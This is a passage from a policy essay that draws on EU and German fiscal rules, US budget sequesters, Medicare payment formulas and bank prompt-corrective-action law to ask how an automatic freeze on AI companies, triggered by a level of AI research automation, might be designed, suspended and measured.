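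Some of the experience does apply, because the Fed's 2020 promise shows the risk of drafting a trigger or an exit with only one danger in mind. Under the invented AI law, a company without the auditor's certificate would stay frozen even if a reckless rival caught up. Drafters could add a second exit for this case and name an official who must consider it by a fixed date, since the Fed's general escape clause did not lead anyone to act in time.

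Lohmann's costly override could also work for AI. A legislature could appoint a regulator known for caution and let ministers overrule her only by a published order. Other countries' constitutions may allow this, but in the United States *Slaughter* makes it much harder. The law firm Jones Day (2026) concludes that Congress can no longer shield the principal officers of executive agencies from removal, though the ruling leaves open the position of lower-ranking officials. AI regulation has no obvious counterpart to the early national banks, the precedent that preserved the Fed's exception. A president who disliked a freeze could therefore dismiss the head of the agency before she ordered it, without publishing an order or giving a reason. He would still have to name a replacement and face any public anger, but those obstacles are small compared with the ones that have kept Cook in office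 for more than a year.

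## Fiscal rules and their escape clauses in the European Union and Germany

Fiscal rules limit how much a government may borrow. The law separates a central bank from the politicians who want lower interest rates, but the politicians who must obey fiscal rules also write them and often judge whether anyone has broken them. A government that had promised to restrain its own AI industry would be in much the same position. European governments have tried to bind themselves with fiscal rules since the 1990s, and their main difficulty has been deciding what counts as an emergency.

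### The 3 percent limit and who enforces it

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 limited yearly government deficits to 3 percent of GDP (the value of what an economy produces in a year) and public debt to 60 percent for countries that wanted to share a currency. If a government always runs a deficit of d percent of GDP, and GDP grows by g percent a year before adjusting for inflation, its debt ends up at about d/g times GDP. The two limits are therefore consistent if GDP grows by 5 percent a year, since 3/5 is 60 percent. If GDP grows by only 3 percent, the same deficit leads to a debt of 100 percent.

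The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added a timetable and a scale of fines. When a country breaks a limit, the European Commission can begin an excessive deficit procedure by reporting on the breach. The finance ministers of the member states, meeting as the Council, then decide whether the deficit is excessive and set a deadline for correcting it. If the government does too little, the ministers can find that it has taken no effective action, give it formal notice and then fine it, provided it uses the euro. Each of these steps originally needed a qualified majority, meaning a large weighted majority of governments. The accused country cannot vote on its own case.

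German governments had demanded the Pact because they feared that other countries would borrow too much. By 2003, Germany and France both had deficits above 3 percent for the second year running. The Commission asked the ministers to find that neither had done enough and to give both formal notice, the last step before sanctions. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. On 25 November 2003 the proposals failed to get a qualified majority. The ministers instead adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold in return for promises of smaller deficits.

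The Commission sued, and on 13 July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the conclusions. It held that ministers could not replace the treaty's procedure with their own arrangement, or rewrite their earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But it also held that ministers had no duty to adopt what the Commission proposed. Without a majority, the procedure went no further. Governments could therefore get the same result lawfully by failing to agree. They loosened the Pact anyway in 2005, with longer deadlines and more grounds for leniency.

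After the euro area's debt crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule for fines. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission proposes for a euro country stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. This makes it much harder for a few large countries to protect each other. But the change matters only if the ministers first find that the country has taken no effective action and the Commission then proposes a substantial fine. In July 2016 the ministers made that finding about Spain and Portugal, but the Commission proposed fines of zero and the ministers let the proposal stand.

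Spain and Austria have paid fines for misreporting statistics, but no country has paid one for an excessive deficit. The 2011 change gave the Commission more responsibility for punishing governments, but the Commission was no more willing to do so than the ministers had been. An automatic AI law could fail in the same way if a regulator who wants to avoid the freeze questions a company's figures instead of certifying them.

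The procedure still operates, though slowly. On 24 November 2026 the Commission reviewed all the member states, ten of which were under an excessive deficit procedure. EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) reports that the Commission took no further steps against eight of them, which remain bound by the Council's recommendations until the Commission reviews them again in spring. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'de 13 ülkenin bütçe disiplini mercek altında*, it asked the ministers to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective action, which could lead to sanctions. Only Bulgaria could be fined, because Hungary does not use the euro, but Hungary could lose EU funds.

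The Commission also judged the draft budgets of 17 euro countries for 2027. It found eight compliant, two, including Germany's, at risk of breaking the rules, and six at risk of breaking them materially. It left Bulgaria's for later. According to il Giornale's *Vergogna Ue. La Germania sfora, ma per Berlino nessuna procedura di infrazione* (2026), the Commission also found that Germany did not meet the deficit criterion, but put off a procedure because the forecasts for 2026 were uncertain.

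Two months earlier, Italy had learned that its own procedure would stay open because its 2025 deficit was 3.1 percent, as Euractiv's *Italien bleibt in der Haushaltszwangsjacke der EU gefangen* reports. A deficit below 3 percent would have ended it. The cases differ because Italy had entered the procedure after a far larger deficit. Even so, a tenth of a percentage point kept Italy in the procedure, while uncertainty was enough to postpone it for a government not yet under it.

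### An emergency that lasted almost four years

The 2011 reform also added a general escape clause, which allows all member states to depart from their budget plans during a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. The Commission proposed using it on 20 March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of Europe, and the finance ministers agreed three days later. Governments could then pay wages and keep companies in business without asking permission for each measure. The Pact probably could not have survived without the clause, because almost every government would have broken it at once.

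The clause worked less well at returning governments to the normal rules. The law set no end date. In March 2021 the Commission said its main test for ending the clause would be whether the economy had returned to its level at the end of 2019. The economy had done so by the end of 2021, but the Commission had already decided to keep the clause through 2022. In May 2022 it extended the clause through 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and energy prices. At the time it forecast that the EU economy would grow by 2.7 percent in 2022 and 2.3 percent in 2023. Despite real uncertainty, this was not the severe downturn that the clause required.

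The general escape clause ended after 2023, and in July 2024 EU finance ministers opened excessive deficit procedures against seven countries. The rules had returned only after governments rewrote them in April 2024. Each country now agrees a path for its net spending over four years, or up to seven if it promises reforms and investment. Countries with debt above 90 percent of GDP must reduce it by an average of one percentage point a year. Fines became much smaller, up to 0.05 percent of GDP every six months, partly in the hope that they would be imposed. The general escape clause now lasts one year, though the ministers can renew it.

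### The defence clause and how it grew

The 2024 rules also have an escape clause for single countries. A state may use it when exceptional circumstances beyond its control have a major effect on its public finances. According to EU Reporter, the state makes a request, the Commission assesses it and makes a recommendation, and the Council decides. In March 2025 the Commission invited all member states to apply together so they could spend more on defence.

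By July 2025 the clause covered 15 states (Euronews, 2025). Germany followed in October and Austria in February 2026, although Austria was already under an excessive deficit procedure (Agence Europe, *Austria authorised to activate escape clause in Stability Pact*, 2026). Spain became the eighteenth in June (Agence Europe, *Spain authorised to activate Stability and Growth Pact flexibility*). On 9 November the ministers approved the clause for Italy, bringing the total to 19 of the EU's 27 members (Euronews, *L'Ue ha attivato la clausola sulla flessibilità dell'Italia*, 2026).

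The clause has firmer limits than the general one had in 2020. Heimberger (2026), in *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, explains that a state may exceed its spending path by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028. Only increases in defence spending since a reference year count, which for most countries is 2021. In its document on Spain's request, the Council of the EU adds that officials will settle the exact amounts once they have the final figures, so that governments use the extra room only for defence.

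Since June 2026 the clause has also covered some measures that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels, up to 0.3 percent of GDP a year and 0.6 percent in total. Italy had not used the clause when it covered only defence. According to *Clausola salvaguardia Nec Italia* (2026), Italy's approved spending flexibility for defence and energy is up to 0.6 percent of GDP a year in 2027 and 2028. The finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, called the approval an "Italian battle" that would be useful to everyone (Bonini, 2026, *Difesa ed energia, anche il Consiglio approva la flessibilità di spesa*).

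It is also doubtful that the clause responds to an emergency. Spain applied in April 2026, more than four years after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, and Heimberger describes Europe's higher defence spending as structural. A need that will still exist in 2029 calls for higher taxes, other savings or a different rule. Heimberger expects governments to face that choice when the clause expires, especially where debt is high. He thinks this may explain why Italy had not activated the clause by October and why Portugal used little of the extra spending it allowed. If he is right, the duty to return to the rule restrained some governments before it applied to them. It is much less certain to restrain the others in 2028, because contracts signed by then remain eligible even if the payments come later.

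### The German debt brake

Germany wrote a stricter limit into its constitution in 2009. The debt brake allows the federal government a structural deficit, meaning one adjusted for the business cycle, of up to 0.35 percent of GDP, or roughly €15 billion a year. When output is 2 percent below normal, the federal deficit automatically rises by about 0.4 percent of GDP because tax revenue falls and spending on unemployment rises. The government may then borrow about 0.75 percent of GDP. In a boom, the same calculation reduces what it may borrow.

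The rule has an exception for natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are beyond the state's control and seriously harm its finances. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, must vote to invoke the exception, not just a majority of those present. A governing coalition normally has enough seats to do this. The Bundestag must also adopt a plan to repay the extra debt within a reasonable time.

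Legislators used the exception for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The duty to repay the pandemic loans turned out to be flexible. The first plan was to start repayment in 2023 and take 20 years, but the Bundestag later moved the start to 2028 and the end to 2058.

At the end of 2021, a new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats found that the government had not needed €60 billion of the borrowing that the Bundestag had authorised for the pandemic. It moved the authorisation into a fund for climate and energy projects, to use in later years, and argued that this investment would help the economy recover from the pandemic. It passed the change in January 2022 as a retroactive amendment to the 2021 budget.

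The 197 members of the conservative opposition challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which declared it void on 15 November 2023 for three reasons. The legislators had not explained well enough how the climate projects responded to the pandemic. They had used an emergency declared for one year to authorise borrowing in later years, although each year needs its own declaration. They had also amended the 2021 budget too late. The Court left the Bundestag some latitude in choosing measures, but it required a fuller explanation the longer a crisis lasts and the further a measure is from the cause of the crisis.

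After the judgment, the government quickly froze much of its new spending, ended its energy subsidies early and declared an emergency for 2023 when the year was almost over. The coalition fell apart in November 2024, after the finance minister refused to use the war in Ukraine as grounds for suspending the debt brake again. In this period the clause worked as intended, preventing a government with a parliamentary majority and plenty of willing lenders from borrowing as it wished.

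German politicians then changed the rule. Friedrich Merz, whose conservatives had won the case, campaigned in early 2025 on keeping the debt brake. After winning the February election, he agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it, at a time when European governments doubted that the United States would still defend them. A constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. In the new Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left would together have more than a third of the seats, enough to block it. So the outgoing Bundestag met again and passed the amendment on 18 March by 512 votes to 206.

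Defence spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts towards the limit, and neither does some spending on intelligence, civil protection and aid to countries under attack. If Germany spends 3.5 percent of GDP on defence, as NATO countries have agreed to do by 2035, 2.5 percent will be exempt, about seven times the basic limit. The amendment also created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects over 12 years, and allowed the federal states to borrow a combined 0.35 percent of GDP a year.

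The defence exemption requires no declared emergency and has no ceiling, end date or repayment plan. It is therefore a far weaker commitment than the emergency exception it made unnecessary, though it may well be the right policy for a country that had spent too little on defence for decades. Perhaps governments will keep to the 0.35 percent limit for everything else, but the fight over that limit continued in 2026.

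A government-appointed commission tried to agree on a lasting reform. In June it considered a "breathing debt brake" as a last attempt at compromise, according to *Expertenkommission erwägt atmende Schuldenbremse* (2026). In July, n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that the members could not agree and would give the finance minister three proposals. The governing parties are just as divided, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026). Changing the debt brake or its exemptions requires two thirds of the Bundestag, and even if the governing parties agreed with each other and with the Greens, they would be seven votes short and would need help from the Left or the AfD.

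### How often governments keep fiscal rules

The Secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an independent body that advises the Commission, has compared each EU country's results with the rules for every year since 1998. Up to 2019, governments complied in slightly more than half the cases. Countries such as Luxembourg, Sweden and Estonia complied most of the time, while France and Italy complied much less often.

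Figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a wider group of countries are similar, and worse for the pandemic. Its economists counted about 105 countries with at least one fiscal rule in 2021, up from fewer than ten in 1990. In 2020 about nine in ten countries with a deficit limit exceeded it, on average by about 4 percent of GDP. Many used an escape clause, but others had no suitable clause and had to suspend or change the rule.

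A rule that governments break half the time may still affect what they do. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, two IMF economists, estimated in 2018 what European deficits would have been without the 3 percent limit. They found that the limit had made surpluses as well as very large deficits less common, and that more countries ended up close to 3 percent, so the limit acted as a target as well as a ceiling. Similarly, if 59 percent came to look like an officially safe level, AI companies could cluster just below the 60 percent trigger, including some that would otherwise have automated much less of their research.

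Compliance also depends on what a rule limits. In a 2015 IMF study, Till Cordes and colleagues found that governments complied with spending limits more than two thirds of the time, more often than with limits on deficits or debt. A government decides what it spends, whereas its deficit also depends on tax revenue and the state of the economy. By the same reasoning, a company could more easily obey a limit on the computing power it uses for automated research than a limit on how fast its models improve.

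The debt brake had a good record before the pandemic, with German public debt falling from about 80 percent of GDP in 2010 to about 60 percent in 2019. But strong growth and very low interest rates helped a great deal, and nobody can say how much of the fall the rule caused. Critics also blame the debt brake for neglected railways and bridges.

### A clause that suspends an AI freeze

For the reasons already given about rivals, the invented AI law might need an escape clause that lets the government suspend the freeze in a national emergency, for example if a hostile state were about to overtake the frozen companies. The European cases suggest what would keep the government from using the clause so freely that the rest of the law had no effect.

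How well an escape clause works depends largely on who declares the emergency. In the EU, a state's request goes to other governments, which may later want the same approval, and this may help explain why 19 states now have the defence clause. With an AI freeze, the defence ministry might want the frozen company's next model for itself, so it should not be able to declare the emergency alone. Requiring a legislative vote would at least force the government to argue its case in public, and the vote could be held quickly. In March 2020 the Bundestag invoked the debt brake's exception two days after the cabinet proposed it.

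The German Court's demand for a link between the emergency and the measure would also be useful here. If the emergency is a wave of foreign cyberattacks, a company could resume research on defences against them but not on its next consumer product. But research is harder to divide than a budget, because a model that gets better at finding software flaws to repair probably also gets better at AI research. A limit on quantity, like the EU's 1.5 percent, would be easier to check. For example, the clause could allow a frozen company 10 percent more computing power, and inspectors could check the company's records afterwards.

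Fiscal time limits are far too long for AI. At the pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, even a one-year suspension could cover most of the period in which the freeze would be useful. Thirty days would be more reasonable. The rule for renewals may matter more than the first limit, because the EU's general clause stayed in force after its original emergency ended, when a new one arose. The AI law could require a new declaration for any new reason, and a fuller justification each time the government wanted to extend a suspension for the same reason.

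A duty to return to the rule can correct excess borrowing, but it cannot reverse AI progress. A government that borrows too much in an emergency can run smaller deficits later, even if it puts this off until 2058. If a company discovers a better training method while a freeze is suspended, however, its researchers will still know it when the freeze resumes. The law could make the freeze resume on a fixed date without another vote, return the company's computing power to its earlier level and require monitoring of any model built in between. None of this would undo the progress, so the conditions for suspending a freeze have to be stricter than they are for emergency borrowing.

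Courts have enforced such conditions, but slowly. The Court of Justice took almost eight months to rule on the ministers' decision of November 2003, and the German Court ruled on the €60 billion almost 22 months after the Bundestag's vote. If a court took that long to rule on the suspension of an AI freeze, its judgment might only establish that the suspension had been unlawful. Courts can act faster on urgent requests, as in March 2025, when the German Court took only days to reject applications to stop the outgoing Bundestag from meeting. An AI law would need a similar procedure, with the freeze remaining in force until the court had given a provisional ruling.

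Enforcing the clause would also require somebody willing to sue. A company subject to a freeze would challenge it, but would be unlikely to object if the government suspended it. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law even if it hasn't harmed them personally, which is how the opposition brought its case. US courts rarely hear lawsuits from members of Congress over votes they lost, so the same clause would probably be harder to enforce there.

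An escape clause can also be too strict. After the German Court made the temporary exception harder to use, politicians replaced it for defence with a permanent exemption. Fear of losing American protection would have created pressure in any case, but the judgment left fewer other ways to respond to it. Germany needed a two-thirds majority to change its rule, whereas most legislatures could repeal an ordinary AI law with a simple majority. If suspending the freeze for 30 days required a three-fifths vote but repealing it required only a simple majority, a government in a hurry would choose repeal.

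## Automatic triggers in statute and what became of them

The US Congress has passed several laws that were supposed to take effect automatically when a stated condition was met. It could suspend or repeal any of them with another ordinary law, and it usually did. The main exception is a 1991 law that requires regulators to deal with failing banks. It is still in force, and regulators have applied it to hundreds of banks.

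### Deficit limits that kept moving

In 1985 the federal deficit was 5.1 percent of GDP, and Congress and President Reagan could not agree on what to cut. They agreed instead on the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which lowered the permitted deficit each year until it reached zero in 1991. *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the mechanism. Each August, officials forecast the deficit for the coming fiscal year. If the forecast exceeded the limit by more than an allowed margin, which was $10 billion in most years, the president had to order a sequester, meaning automatic cuts by a uniform percentage. Half the savings came from defence. Social Security, Medicaid and many other programmes were exempt.

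| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 ($ billion) | Limit revised in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) | Automatic cuts ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 | 11.7, in full |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 | None |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 | 20.0, until a budget deal replaced them |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 | None |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 | 16.1, later reduced to 4.6 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 | None under these limits, which Congress had replaced |

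*Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) reports that in the three years with a sequester, the deficit exceeded the limit by about $60 billion on average. One reason is that officials relied on a single August forecast of the deficit. Congress could meet the limit by delaying a payment or selling an asset, and if the economy weakened afterwards, no further cuts followed. Congress also raised the limits in 1987, when it repaired the mechanism after the Supreme Court struck it down in *Bowsher v. Synar*.

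One of the act's sponsors later said that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester". He wanted the threat of indiscriminate cuts to force a compromise. By that standard, the deal that ended the second round of cuts after two months was a success, though the stock market crash of October 1987 had also pushed both sides to negotiate.

In 1990 Congress replaced its limits on the deficit with limits on its own decisions. It set ceilings on the spending it approves each year, and a "pay-as-you-go" rule required that new tax and benefit laws, taken together, not add to the deficit. This worked better for a while. Keith notes that in many years Congress avoided automatic cuts by obeying the limits. One small breach in 1991 led to a cut of $13 in every million dollars. By 2000, however, Congress was passing special laws to escape the limits, and in December 2002 it ended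 pay-as-you-go by setting the recorded balance to zero.

### Cuts that no president has ordered

Congress brought pay-as-you-go back in 2010. The White House budget office now keeps two scorecards of what new laws add to the deficit, one averaged over five years and the other over ten. A law that adds $40 billion over ten years puts $4 billion a year on the longer scorecard. If either scorecard shows a net cost when Congress ends its yearly session, the president has 14 days to order cuts in benefit programmes. Many programmes are again exempt, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, can be cut by at most 4 percent.

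No president has ever had to order these cuts. CRS's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws from 2010 to 2025 that kept some or all of their effects off the scorecards, and five that erased existing balances. Together these laws removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year scorecard. Congress sometimes postponed balances before erasing them. It moved the 2022 balance to 2023, then the 2023 and 2024 balances to 2025, and in December 2024 set all balances to zero (CRS 2026).

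The most recent cancellation followed the large tax and spending law of July 2025. Congress passed that law under reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but restricts what a bill may contain, so a clause exempting it from pay-as-you-go might have been out of order. That November, Congress erased the balances in a separate law that funded the government. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits, writes in *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* that the scorecard would otherwise have shown $529 billion for the first year and led to cuts of up to $200 billion. Senate Democrats could have tried to block the cancellation, but they had little reason to let the cuts happen, since House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) had been warning of a $45 billion cut to Medicare.

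### The cuts of 2013

The Budget Control Act of 2011 again used automatic cuts as a threat. A bipartisan committee had to find savings, and the cuts would begin in January 2013 unless Congress enacted at least $1.2 trillion in savings. The committee failed, and the cuts took effect after Congress delayed them by two months and reduced them by $24 billion.

The automatic cuts in the Budget Control Act had two parts, which fared very differently. The first lowered the ceilings on yearly spending for defence and domestic agencies until 2021. CRS's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) lists four deals that raised these ceilings, in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. *Discretionary Spending Levels Under the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018* (Driessen and Labonte, 2018) reports that the 2018 deal reversed $80 billion of that year's $97 billion in cuts. Even so, the ceilings probably had some effect. The Congressional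 Budget Office (CBO) found in *Discretionary Appropriations Under the Budget Control Act* (2019) that yearly spending for defence and domestic agencies fell by 17 percent after inflation between 2011 and 2018, although the end of recession stimulus and smaller wars abroad explain part of the fall.

The second part cut benefit programmes, including Medicare payments by 2 percent. It was due to end in 2021, but the White House (2026) lists a series of laws that have extended it to 2032, and into 2033 for Medicare. Congress suspended the Medicare cut for almost two years during the pandemic and then let it return. Congress has extended the cuts largely for accounting reasons. When it wants to spend more now, it can extend them by a year or two and count the future savings against the new spending.

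### Doctors' fees and a board without members

In 1997 Congress adopted a formula, the sustainable growth rate, to control what Medicare paid doctors. If spending on their services exceeded a target, the formula was to cut their fees by up to 7 percent a year until it had recovered the excess. It cut fees by 4.8 percent in 2002 but never again. CRS's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) counts 17 laws that overrode it between 2003 and April 2014, some for only a month.

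Each override made the next one harder to refuse. Spending stayed above the target, so the excess grew, and from late 2006 each override provided that when it expired, fees would fall to the level the formula would have set by then. The cut due in January 2012 was 27.4 percent. Legislators might have defended a 5 percent cut as an unpleasant saving, but a 27 percent cut could have led many doctors to stop treating Medicare patients. Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, just before a 21 percent cut. *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement* (2015) reports that medical groups had lobbied for repeal for more than a decade.

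The formula may still have saved money. CRFB (2015) calculates that since 2004 Congress had offset 98 percent of the overrides with savings elsewhere, and estimates that this reduced deficits by $165 billion. It concedes that some savings were gimmicks and others would arrive up to ten years later.

In the 2010 health reform, Congress tried to take decisions about Medicare savings out of its own hands by creating the Independent Payment Advisory Board, a panel of 15 independent experts. Medicare's chief actuary would compare the growth of spending per patient with a target. If growth exceeded the target, the board had to propose savings of up to 1.5 percent of Medicare spending, and the government had to carry them out unless Congress found equivalent ones. If the board proposed nothing, the health secretary had to propose the savings instead.

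Nobody ever joined the board. According to the health research organisation KFF's *FAQs* (2017), growth had stayed below the target every year since 2013, and the actuary did not expect it to exceed the target until 2021. Congress abolished the board anyway in February 2018, with the support of nearly the whole medical profession (AJMC, 2018). In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Several ACA cost-check measures repealed, delayed* (2018), John McDonough, who helped draft the reform, described the opponents of its cost controls as "groups that would have faced the sharp end of those measures".

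### Banks that run out of capital

US bank regulators once had wide freedom to decide how to treat a weak bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, studied 72 banks struggling to meet capital requirements in *Bank Supervision* (1991). In about half the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. Regulators preferred to work informally with bankers. In testimony the same year, GAO said regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and proposed a "tripwire system" that would force them to. Congress had just paid for the collapse of hundreds of savings banks, and in December 1991 it adopted a version of the idea, called prompt corrective action.

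A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, so it shows how much the bank can lose before it cannot repay its depositors. The law sorts banks into five categories by capital. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds in force at the time. The table uses the simplest measures, which compare capital with total assets. Banks also had to meet two ratios that gave more weight to risky assets.

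| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5 percent or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4 percent or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4 percent | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3 percent | Stricter measures, such as a forced share sale or the dismissal of managers |
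| Critically undercapitalized | 2 percent or less | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The financial crisis was the law's first severe test. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without meeting the trigger.

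The law's main purpose was to protect the insurance fund, yet the fund lost money on each of the 270 failures. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that had bypassed the process. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But this comparison covers only banks that failed. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, said that many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and some may have survived the crisis for that reason.

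GAO attributed much of the disappointment to the use of capital as the indicator. Capital falls only when a bank records its losses, and by then it is often too late. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters before they failed. Other indicators gave one to two years' warning. In early 2008, for example, bad loans made up 4.5 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.3 percent at healthy ones. A trigger based on bad loans would have fired earlier, but it would also have fired at some banks that were in no danger. GAO acknowledged that any threshold has to balance the risk of acting too late against the risk of acting on sound banks.

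Regulators were free to act before the trigger, and they usually knew which banks were weak. Most of the failed banks that GAO checked had been on a watch list, typically for 21 months before they failed. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28 percent had faced no other enforcement action until their last 90 days. The trigger came late, but it did make regulators act. Federal officials told GAO that it helped state regulators close banks despite "significant pressure to forbear". They also said that the 90 days allowed before closure gave buyers time to inspect a bank, which led to higher bids.

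GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers based on other signs of trouble. The regulators set up a working group and decided not to ask Congress for any.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without meeting the trigger. At the end of 2022 its parent company had a capital ratio of 12 percent, above the average for companies its size. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, but most of that loss did not count against its capital. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, so when customers learned of the losses they rushed to withdraw their money. Signature Bank, also well capitalized by its reported ratios, failed two days later. The FDIC expected the two failures to cost its deposit insurance fund $22.5 billion.

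Discretionary supervision also failed. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that examiners had raised concerns about how Silicon Valley Bank managed risk and liquidity as early as 2018. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank collapsed eight months later. The FDIC took no formal steps against Signature Bank until the day before it failed.

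A neighbouring section of the same law covers problems other than capital, including interest rate risk and fast growth, but since 1994 regulators have had considerable freedom over when to use it. Federal Reserve officials told GAO they had not used it to increase pressure on banks, and the FDIC had done so three times since January 2018. The capital rule had applied to 569 banks in less than five years. Regulators have other powers that serve much the same purpose as the neighbouring section, so this comparison understates how much they did, but it is consistent with what GAO had found in 1991.

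GAO then asked Congress to require triggers other than capital. FDIC officials saw some merit in this but cautioned that the warning signs of past crises might not matter in the next one. Federal Reserve officials said more specific criteria could limit examiners' judgement. Congress had not acted by February 2026, according to GAO, and in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures.

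### Why some triggers lasted

It seems plausible that a trigger lasts longer if it affects few parties, acts in small steps, needs no new vote and has somebody to defend it, but the cases only partly support this.

| Trigger | Who bears the consequence | Size of the step | Who gains from keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit limits, 1985 | Defence and many domestic programmes | 4 to 11 percent | Opponents of deficits | Eased, then replaced in 1990 |
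| Pay-as-you-go, 2010 | Medicare and other benefits | Up to 4 percent for Medicare | Opponents of deficits | Never used |
| Spending ceilings, 2011 | Defence and domestic agencies | Up to $97 billion a year | Opponents of spending | Eased four times, expired in 2021 |
| Medicare cut, 2011 | Hospitals and doctors | 2 percent | Legislators who need savings on paper | Still in force |
| Doctors' fee formula, 1997 | Doctors | 5 percent, later over 20 percent | Opponents of deficits | Used once, overridden 17 times, repealed |
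| Payment Advisory Board, 2010 | Hospitals, insurers and others | Up to 1.5 percent | Nobody with much influence | Repealed before use |
| Bank capital rule, 1991 | One weak bank at a time | Gradual, up to closure | The FDIC and the banks that finance its fund | Still in force |

Some of these triggers may have lasted because they were harder to cancel. All of them took effect without a new vote, so that feature cannot explain the difference. The budget cuts were due on known dates, often when Congress was about to pass a large spending law to which it could add a clause cancelling them. A bank can fall to the capital threshold at any time of year, and few legislators would propose an act of Congress to save one small bank.

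The number of parties matters less than whether they can organise beforehand. Every doctor who treated Medicare patients knew that the formula applied to them. In 1991, few bankers can have expected their own banks to close, and a bank about to fail has little influence. Large banks are in a stronger position. In 2011 some officials told GAO that large banks were more likely to receive help or extra time, and in 2023 the Treasury used an emergency exception to protect all deposits at both failed banks, as GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) reports. The hypothetical AI law with the 60 percent trigger would also affect few companies, but everyone already knows which ones, so they can organise well before the freeze begins.

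Small steps seem to help, judging by the 2 percent Medicare cut, but they did not save the Payment Advisory Board. The doctors' fee formula suggests that suspended restrictions should not be allowed to accumulate. If an AI freeze returned a company's computing power to its earlier level after every suspension, the required reduction would grow each time, and so would the pressure to suspend the freeze again. The law could instead hold the company at whatever level it had reached, which would be less strict but easier to keep in force.

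The explanation that best fits the outcomes is that a trigger survives when someone has a reason to defend it. The FDIC's fund loses money when regulators close a bank too late, and other banks have to refill it, so both the FDIC and those banks have a reason to defend a trigger for closing banks early. However, it is easy to find a defender for a law after it has survived. Seven triggers from one country, four of which affected Medicare, are also too few to tell the explanations apart.

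Some of these laws were also meant to force a bargain, so counting how often Congress cancelled them may understate what they achieved. To force a bargain, a law has to threaten something neither side wants, which also gives both sides a reason to cancel it. That is acceptable if the aim is a budget deal, but legislators who want AI research to stop in an emergency need a response they would still be willing to see carried out.

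The bank rule may have lasted partly because of its main defect, which is that capital is a late signal. Most banks closed under the rule have little left to lose by then, and their owners have little to offer anyone who might rescue them. A company that met the 60 percent trigger, by contrast, would probably be at the height of its success and have plenty to offer anyone who might help it.

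## What an automatic AI trigger could measure

US bank regulators had a number that every bank already calculated each quarter, but AI regulators have nothing comparable. Outsiders must be able to observe and verify any indicator that starts a freeze automatically. The indicator must also stay meaningful as the technology changes, and a regulator must be able to defend it in court.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), from benchmark scores to how researchers spend their working hours. They recommend reading several together because none tracks automation perfectly, and they do not name a level at which anyone should act. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such figures, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed a threshold.

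### Seven possible indicators

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, is the easiest quantity to check. For a language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text and N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each token. If N is 1 trillion and D is 15 trillion, training compute is about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector can compare that figure with the company's chips and electricity use.

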